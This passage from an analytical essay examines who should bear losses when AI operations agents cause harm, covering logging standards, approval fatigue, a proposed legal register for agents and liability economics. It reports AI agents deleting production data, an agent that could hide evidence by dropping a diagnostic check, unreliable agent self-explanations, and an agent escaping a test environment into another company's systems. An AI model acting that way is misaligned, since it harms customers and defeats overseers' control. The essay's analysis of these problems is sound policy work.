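| Rich Authorization Requests | Detailed limits, such as permission to restart one service | Available |
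| Transaction Tokens | The original authority, carried along a chain of people and agents | Emerging |
| WIMSE | Identities that work across several systems | Emerging |

An operator could use existing standards to build a good record of its own agents' work, but hand-overs between companies depend more on standards that are still emerging.

### What vendors should supply

The Coalition for Secure AI lists the data that an agent should produce: its identity and session, every use of a tool with the exact settings, its reasoning if available, its messages to other agents, any human override and any attempt to cross a boundary. The list leaves out the name of the person who delegated the authority and the version of the policy that allowed the action, so a company could collect everything on it and still not know who authorised the restart.

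The Coalition asks for more evidence the more autonomy an agent has. If a person approves each plan, the organisation should have evidence that the approval process works, and should test every three months that people can override the agent. If the agent acts alone, the organisation should keep comprehensive logs of its actions and test the kill switch monthly or after each deployment.

The material the Coalition asks vendors to supply is less useful after an incident. As an example of a minimum, it asks companies that supply agent platforms for documents on how the agent behaves and how to override it, plus an auditor's report on the company's security controls. For cloud providers, it lists an auditor's report, a summary of security tests and commitments on responding to incidents. None of these would show what happened to the checkout at 3.04 a.m. A customer that wants the logs of a particular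 change should ask for them explicitly in its contract.

### What even a good record can't prove

The record shows that the duty manager approved the deletion, but not that she understood it or knew that the sales report still used one of the disks. NIST warns that people who get too many approval requests learn to click "allow" by reflex, which undermines the accountability that approval is supposed to provide.

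It can help if the record also includes what the prompt showed and how long she took to approve it. An approval after two seconds suggests that she didn't read four disk names. An approval after ten minutes is much weaker evidence that she did, because she may have been doing something else. Investigators should also check how many other requests she received that day.

The agent's reasoning needs even more caution because, like the PocketOS agent's confession, it may not describe what caused the action. The Coalition's reasoning logs are therefore better used as leads than as proof. Suppose the agent wrote that it had proposed a rebuild because memory was low, but its input also included an old support ticket recommending one. An engineer could rerun the case several times with and without the ticket. If the agent proposed a rebuild only when the ticket was included, the ticket was probably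 the cause.

That test requires the original inputs and the same model version. The shop can save the inputs, but the vendor may have retired the model by the time anyone asks.

Often the provider also holds the evidence that a customer would need against it. If one of the provider's own agents breaks a shared switch, the shop has no log of the change at all. Even in its own account, CloudTrail's standard event history goes back only 90 days, so a shop that complains after four months may find nothing unless it has set up longer storage. The Coalition says platform providers should let customers control how long logs last. A cautious customer would copy its logs to storage that neither the agent nor its vendor can change, and ask the vendor to agree in advance to preserve its own records after an incident. (Some customers have legal duties to keep logs anyway.)

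### Should every agent be registered under a legal person?

Blycha and colleagues argue that better technical records won't be enough. Existing protocols can establish that an agent exists and had permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether the person who authorised it was entitled to. A token could be technically valid even if the manager who signed it had no right to approve deletions.

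The Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), proposed in November 2026, would list each agent in an independent register as a "legal object" tied to one or more identified legal persons (people or organisations). Legal terms that software can apply would be cryptographically attached to the agent, and the software would check the agent's actions against them as it worked. The design also includes a "legal kill switch" to withdraw the agent's authority.

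Registration would add little for an agent in the shop's own AWS account, because AWS knows whose account it is and its contract already makes the customer responsible. The register would be more useful for the clean-up agent, or for an agent from a company the shop has never dealt with. South and colleagues' signed delegation could also show such an agent's authority, but only if the shop trusted whoever had vouched for the signer's identity, and an independent register could provide that trust.

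The register still wouldn't settle who was at fault. A car's registration identifies its keeper, who may not have been driving. An agent can also be linked to more than one legal person. If the register listed both the clean-up agent's vendor and the shop without dividing their duties, they could argue about the deletion much as they would now.

Blycha and colleagues think companies will need some form of this architecture to use autonomous agents responsibly at scale. That seems too strong for agents that stay inside one organisation, because the organisation can name a responsible person in its own records. The case is better for agents that work across companies, but it depends on nearly everyone joining, since the owners of the agents that are hardest to trace would be least likely to register them. The paper's open questions include how the register would be governed, its basis in legislation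 and how the whole design would be tested.

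## Should vendors carry more of the loss?

Vendors should probably carry more of the loss from their agents' mistakes, at least where they could have prevented the mistake cheaply for all their customers at once. They shouldn't carry all of it, because customers can take some precautions more cheaply than anyone else. Standard contracts leave nearly all of the loss with the customer. Even a perfect record of who authorised a change can't show whether that is a good arrangement.

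There are three main positions. One leaves the loss with the customer, and another moves more of it to the vendor. The third divides it, depending on either who controlled the safeguard that failed or how independently the agent was working.

### Leaving the loss with the customer

The customer decides what the agent can reach and whether it must ask before making changes. The customer also knows what its systems are worth and can keep backups, which limit the damage from a deletion whatever caused it. A customer that pays for its own losses has a good reason to do all this carefully.

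In *Final Authority in AI Governance*, Wang (2026) asks whether the developer of a model or the organisation using it should have the final say over an agent's important actions. One example is a change to production, where the developer sees only the command. Whether the change is acceptable depends on which services rely on the system, whether anyone can roll the change back, whether the organisation allows changes at that hour and who may approve them. Wang would let developers decide whether to release a dangerous capability and let the organisation decide on each action. Both would have to agree when the capability and the action both carry serious risks.

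The paper favours one design for approving and recording agents' actions, and Wang acknowledges that closeness to that design could bias the comparison. But the point about local knowledge holds whichever design a customer uses.

Wang, though, is arguing about authority, and says the organisation should decide because it bears the consequences. Adding that it should bear the consequences because it decides would be circular. Wang's principle that authority and consequences belong together also applies to vendors. Microsoft decides when Azure SRE Agent switches to a newer model, and it chose Autonomous as the starting mode for response plans, so by that principle it should bear some of the consequences of those choices.

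Customers may also have less control than this position assumes. Wang cites an IBM survey from June 2026 in which two-thirds of technology chiefs were accountable for AI systems they didn't fully control.

### Moving more of it to the vendor

The vendor designs the agent, sets its defaults and sees its failures across all customers. Suppose a flaw makes the agent destroy a database about once in 2,500 years of use by a single customer. Most customers will never see it happen, but a vendor with 10,000 customers will see about four cases a year and could fix the flaw after the first.

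The loss has to fall on some organisation, because it can't fall on the agent. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) describes an agent assigned to rescue a failed physics simulation. It could make the run finish by loosening a numerical tolerance or dropping a diagnostic check, which would hide the evidence the scientists needed. A scientist tempted by the same shortcut knows that it could damage her career, but the agent has no career to damage, so the consequences fall on the people and organisations around it. Engineers can retrain the agent or switch it off afterwards, but DeBardeleben regards that as repair rather than deterrence.

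Liability therefore affects an agent's next action only if it has already led a company to narrow the agent's permissions, add an independent reviewer or make changes reversible. That is a reason to put the loss on whoever can do those things. This doesn't always favour the customer, and DeBardeleben mostly has in mind the organisation that deploys the agent. The shop can narrow the agent's role, but only the vendor can redesign the agent.

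*Governing AI Agents* (2025), which applies agency law and economics to AI, suggests allocating liability by who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right. A large vendor often meets both criteria because it has those resources, holds the safety test results and can change the design. A small vendor may be able to prevent the harm but lack the resources to put it right.

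The article also warns against copying agency law too literally. Under that law, the more control someone has over a person acting for them, the more liable they tend to be for that person's actions. If courts applied that to AI, a company could reduce its liability by supervising its agent less. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) raises the related concern that the more independence people attribute to software, the more companies will try to limit their liability for what it does.

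### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, the nearest human may take the blame despite having had little control, which protects the system's reputation. The title compares that person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, so the autopilot disconnected and left the pilots in control without the usual protection against a stall. They pulled the nose up when they should have lowered it. The plane's angle then became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot began to correct the angle, the warning came back. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing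 them, but had not yet replaced the ones on this plane. American news reports focused on the pilots.

The shop's duty manager could end up in a similar position. She wakes at 3 a.m., reads a summary that the agent wrote and presses Approve. If the deletion destroys the order records, the log will contain her name. Whether the blame would be unfair depends on what the prompt showed her, how long she had and whether she could realistically refuse. (The same facts would settle how much blame the engineer in Amazon's Kiro outage deserved.)

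*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points to the same imbalance, in which the person who approves the last step is exposed to liability but the designer of the faulty memory or search feature that caused the error is not. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that companies shift liability to users by keeping a "human in the loop" while disclaiming responsibility for the harm their products do.

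Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients overdoses while indicating to technicians that it hadn't delivered the dose. Plaintiffs and the press blamed the manufacturer. Elish notes that the technicians couldn't have known about the fault, and that the story became public only after months of inquiries.

Elish writes about public blame, not legal liability, but a recent experiment suggests the two may be connected. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), 199 Americans acted as jurors, each in two of four invented cases. In one case, an electronics shop and a restaurant share a web server. The restaurant's owner asks an AI system to fix his slow website, and the AI frees up space by deleting old orders, most of them the shop's. The shop loses $100,000. It had ignored two emails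 recommending free backups, but the company behind the AI could easily have made it ask permission first.

The participants first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company and the AI itself. They assigned the AI some of the fault in 37 per cent of their verdicts on the deleted orders. Nguyen and colleagues then explained that the AI couldn't legally be at fault and asked everyone to divide the fault again. In another case, two participants had both first assigned 10 per cent to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. The second time, one gave the AI's whole share to the company, while the other raised the victim's share to 25 per cent and cut the company's to 30.

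Across all four cases, people had blamed the AI in 97 verdicts. In 71 of these (73 per cent), at least part of the AI's share of the blame went to the victim or the user instead of the company. Some of that would happen even if people only scaled up everyone else's share in proportion. By a stricter measure that allows for this, the victim or user took on extra blame in 26 of 95 verdicts (27 per cent).

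The participants judged one-paragraph stories alone, without hearing evidence or arguing with each other as real jurors do. The results also don't show that the company deserved all the blame assigned to the AI. But a vendor could plausibly gain from letting people call a deletion "the AI's mistake", because some of them may then blame the customer for part of it.

### The cheapest cost avoider

Economists and lawyers have a principle that when several parties could have prevented a loss, it should fall on the one who could have done so at the least cost. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi called this party the "cheapest cost avoider".

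Take a safeguard that stops an agent from deleting live databases. These figures are illustrative and cover one year:

- The vendor can build it for $1,000,000. It has 10,000 customers, so that is $100 each.
- A customer that builds its own version pays $5,000.
- The safeguard prevents an expected loss of $800 per customer, a 0.04 per cent chance of losing $2,000,000.

A customer who built the safeguard alone would spend $5,000 to save $800, so no customer should. The vendor should build it, because it would cost $1,000,000 and save customers $8,000,000 in total. But if customers bear the loss and can't tell which agents have the safeguard, the vendor would get nothing back for building it. The vendor may well not bother, and customers will keep losing databases that the safeguard would have saved at a cost of $100 per customer.

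The vendor doesn't have to carry the whole loss to change its mind. It comes out ahead once it bears more than an eighth:

| Vendor pays, per deletion | Vendor's expected saving from the safeguard | Worth building? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | No |
| Up to $12,000 (a year's fees in the earlier example) | $48,000 | No |
| Up to $250,000 | $1,000,000 | Breaks even |
| The full $2,000,000 | $8,000,000 | Yes |

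A cap at a year's fees weakens the vendor's incentives most when losses are rare and large. If the same expected loss of $800 came from an 8 per cent chance of losing $10,000, every loss would fall below a $12,000 cap, and a vendor liable up to the cap would build the safeguard.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches a similar result in a formal model. Companies that bear only a fraction of the harm from their AI systems check them too little, and their checking approaches zero as that fraction does. This also applies to the shop, which doesn't bear the losses of the restaurants that buy from it.

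Courts could also take away what the vendor gained. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes proposals to use the law of unjust enrichment, which requires a company to give up profits it made unfairly at others' expense. Here that might be the $1,000,000 the vendor saved by leaving the safeguard out. If the vendor always had to repay that sum, it would gain nothing by omitting the safeguard, but customers would recover only an eighth of their losses.

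### Dividing the loss

The cheapest cost avoider is often the customer. A plausible division looks like this:

| Safeguard | Who can probably provide it most cheaply | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before a deletion takes effect | Vendor or host | One change protects every customer |
| Trial of a new version on a few systems | Vendor | It controls the release |
| Prompt that shows what a change will destroy | Vendor | It designs the prompt |
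| Role that allows only the changes needed | Customer, if the platform offers narrow roles | It knows which changes it needs |
| Clear names for live databases | Customer | It named them |
| Tested backup | Customer, or the host for a fee | The customer knows which data matters |

Under this version of the third position, whoever controlled the failed safeguard pays. This is the fairest rule, but it can be expensive to apply. In the PocketOS deletion, several safeguards controlled by three companies failed. Working out each company's share could cost more than a $12,000 claim is worth. The parties could avoid much of that cost by agreeing on a list like this one in advance.

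The loss could be divided according to the agent's autonomy, as the Coalition for Secure AI divides accountability. This is simpler because the run mode is on record, but it could let the customer pass on the loss by changing a setting. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) would instead hold the people who configure the agent responsible, and make them pay even if no one proves they were careless. That gives little guidance on how to divide the loss between the shop and Microsoft, because both configure Azure SRE Agent.

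A plain percentage split can also work. Suppose a backup costs each customer $300 and prevents a separate expected loss of $2,000. A customer will keep a backup if it bears more than 15 per cent of its losses, and the vendor will build its safeguard if it bears more than 12.5 per cent. So any split that gives the vendor between 12.5 and 85 per cent gives both a reason to take these precautions. In practice, precautions overlap, since a good backup makes a deletion safeguard less valuable, and nobody knows the figures this precisely. But the range is wide enough that the parties wouldn't have to get the split exactly right.

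Parties outside the contract need a different rule. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent broke out of a test environment and into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. DeBardeleben points out that OpenAI had told the agent to pursue advanced attacks, reduced its tendency to refuse and relied on containment that failed. Hugging Face made none of those choices, so it falls outside the argument that a customer should bear the loss because it chose the agent's permissions.

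Nguyen and colleagues suggest joint and several liability for companies and users who deploy or use AI carelessly. A restaurant could then collect its whole award from either the shop or the vendor, as long as the one it chose was partly at fault, and the two would divide the cost between themselves. However, an indemnity like AWS's could require the shop to reimburse the vendor.

### What vendors can say in reply

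Vendors can argue that reputation already makes them careful. Replit and Railway both added safeguards after customers complained in public, without a court order. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reviews economic models in which buyers who can judge a product's safety pay more for a safer one, so liability does little to make sellers more careful. But sellers take less care as safety becomes harder for buyers to judge, and reputation does less to make up for this as competition increases.

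Customers have little information about operations agents, and no vendor publishes a rate of harmful changes that a buyer could compare with a rival's. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is hard to trace to its source, and they can lose market share by doing extra testing. *Operational Agency* (2026) notes that big technology companies already advertise their safety measures, but a shop can't learn from an advertisement how often the agent restarts the wrong service.

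Another reply is that companies can negotiate, which Nguyen and colleagues accept for the company that deploys a system and the one that developed its model, such as Microsoft and OpenAI. But the shop has to take the standard terms. Even if it could bargain, no single customer would pay $1,000,000 for a safeguard that mostly protects the other 9,999 customers.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds this problem in a model of one AI provider that sells to several competing firms. Because each firm negotiates its own fee, the provider may invest too little in safety even though the firms would together pay for more. When the firms pay by subscription, the provider collects a share of the investment's value that depends on its bargaining power. A vendor with no liability would therefore still build the deletion safeguard if it could collect more than an eighth of the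 $8,000,000 through higher fees. The model assumes that the firms know what safety is worth to them. If they don't, the vendor will find it harder to charge for safety.

Vendors would charge more if they carried more of the loss. An extra $100 for a safeguard worth $800 is a good deal, but a vendor that also covers losses it can't prevent has to charge for those too. If it charges everyone the same, a florist with an expected loss of $50 will subsidise a payment company with an expected loss of $50,000. The vendor could avoid this by selling extra cover priced according to each customer's risk. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* predicts such a market, which it calls "liability-as-a-service".

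When Tsoy extends the model to make the provider liable, the results are similar to those without liability, presumably because the two sides can adjust the fee. So if customers understood the risks and could bargain well, it might matter little who was liable. The case for changing the rule depends on how far real customers are from understanding the risks and bargaining well. Small vendors are a further problem, because a company that promises to pay $250,000 may not have the money.

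The most serious objection is that customers will take less care once someone else pays. A shop with full cover might select Privileged without reading the list of roles. Trout cites research suggesting that consumer cover such as extended warranties probably does weaken care overall. Insurers respond by leaving part of each loss with the customer, checking its precautions and refusing some claims. A vendor could do the same, for example by paying for a deletion only if the customer had a tested backup. The shop would also still have to face shoppers whose orders had vanished, which no payment fully makes up for. (Trout works for a company that insures AI, though it didn't fund the article.)

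### The data that would decide it

| Disputed fact | Useful data | Finding that would support moving more of the loss to vendors |
|---|---|---|
| Who can prevent harm most cheaply | Causes of many failures, with the cost of each missing safeguard | Vendors could have prevented most of them with one fix for everyone |
| Whether customers can compare agents | Harmful changes per 1,000, by product, version and run mode | Rates differ widely, but buyers don't choose the safer products |
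| How losses are distributed | Claims and repair costs, including small incidents | A few very large losses make up most of the total |
| Whether cover makes customers careless | Backups and permissions before and after customers get cover | Customers take about as much care as before |
| Whether liability changes vendors' behaviour | Safeguards that vendors add after accepting higher caps | They add more than similar vendors whose caps stayed low |

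The evidence on the first of these facts supports both sides. In the tests on rebuilt incidents, harm depended far more on the situation, which customers can often improve, than on the model. But checks on the agent's tools prevented most of the harm, and a vendor could build many of those checks once for all its customers.

Vendors hold most of the missing data, and insurers could collect some of the rest as a condition of cover.

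A vendor could test whether a higher liability cap makes customers less careful by giving one to a randomly chosen half of them. This wouldn't show whether liability makes vendors more careful, because both halves would be using the same agent. To test that, researchers would have to compare vendors with different caps, or the same vendor before and after its terms changed.
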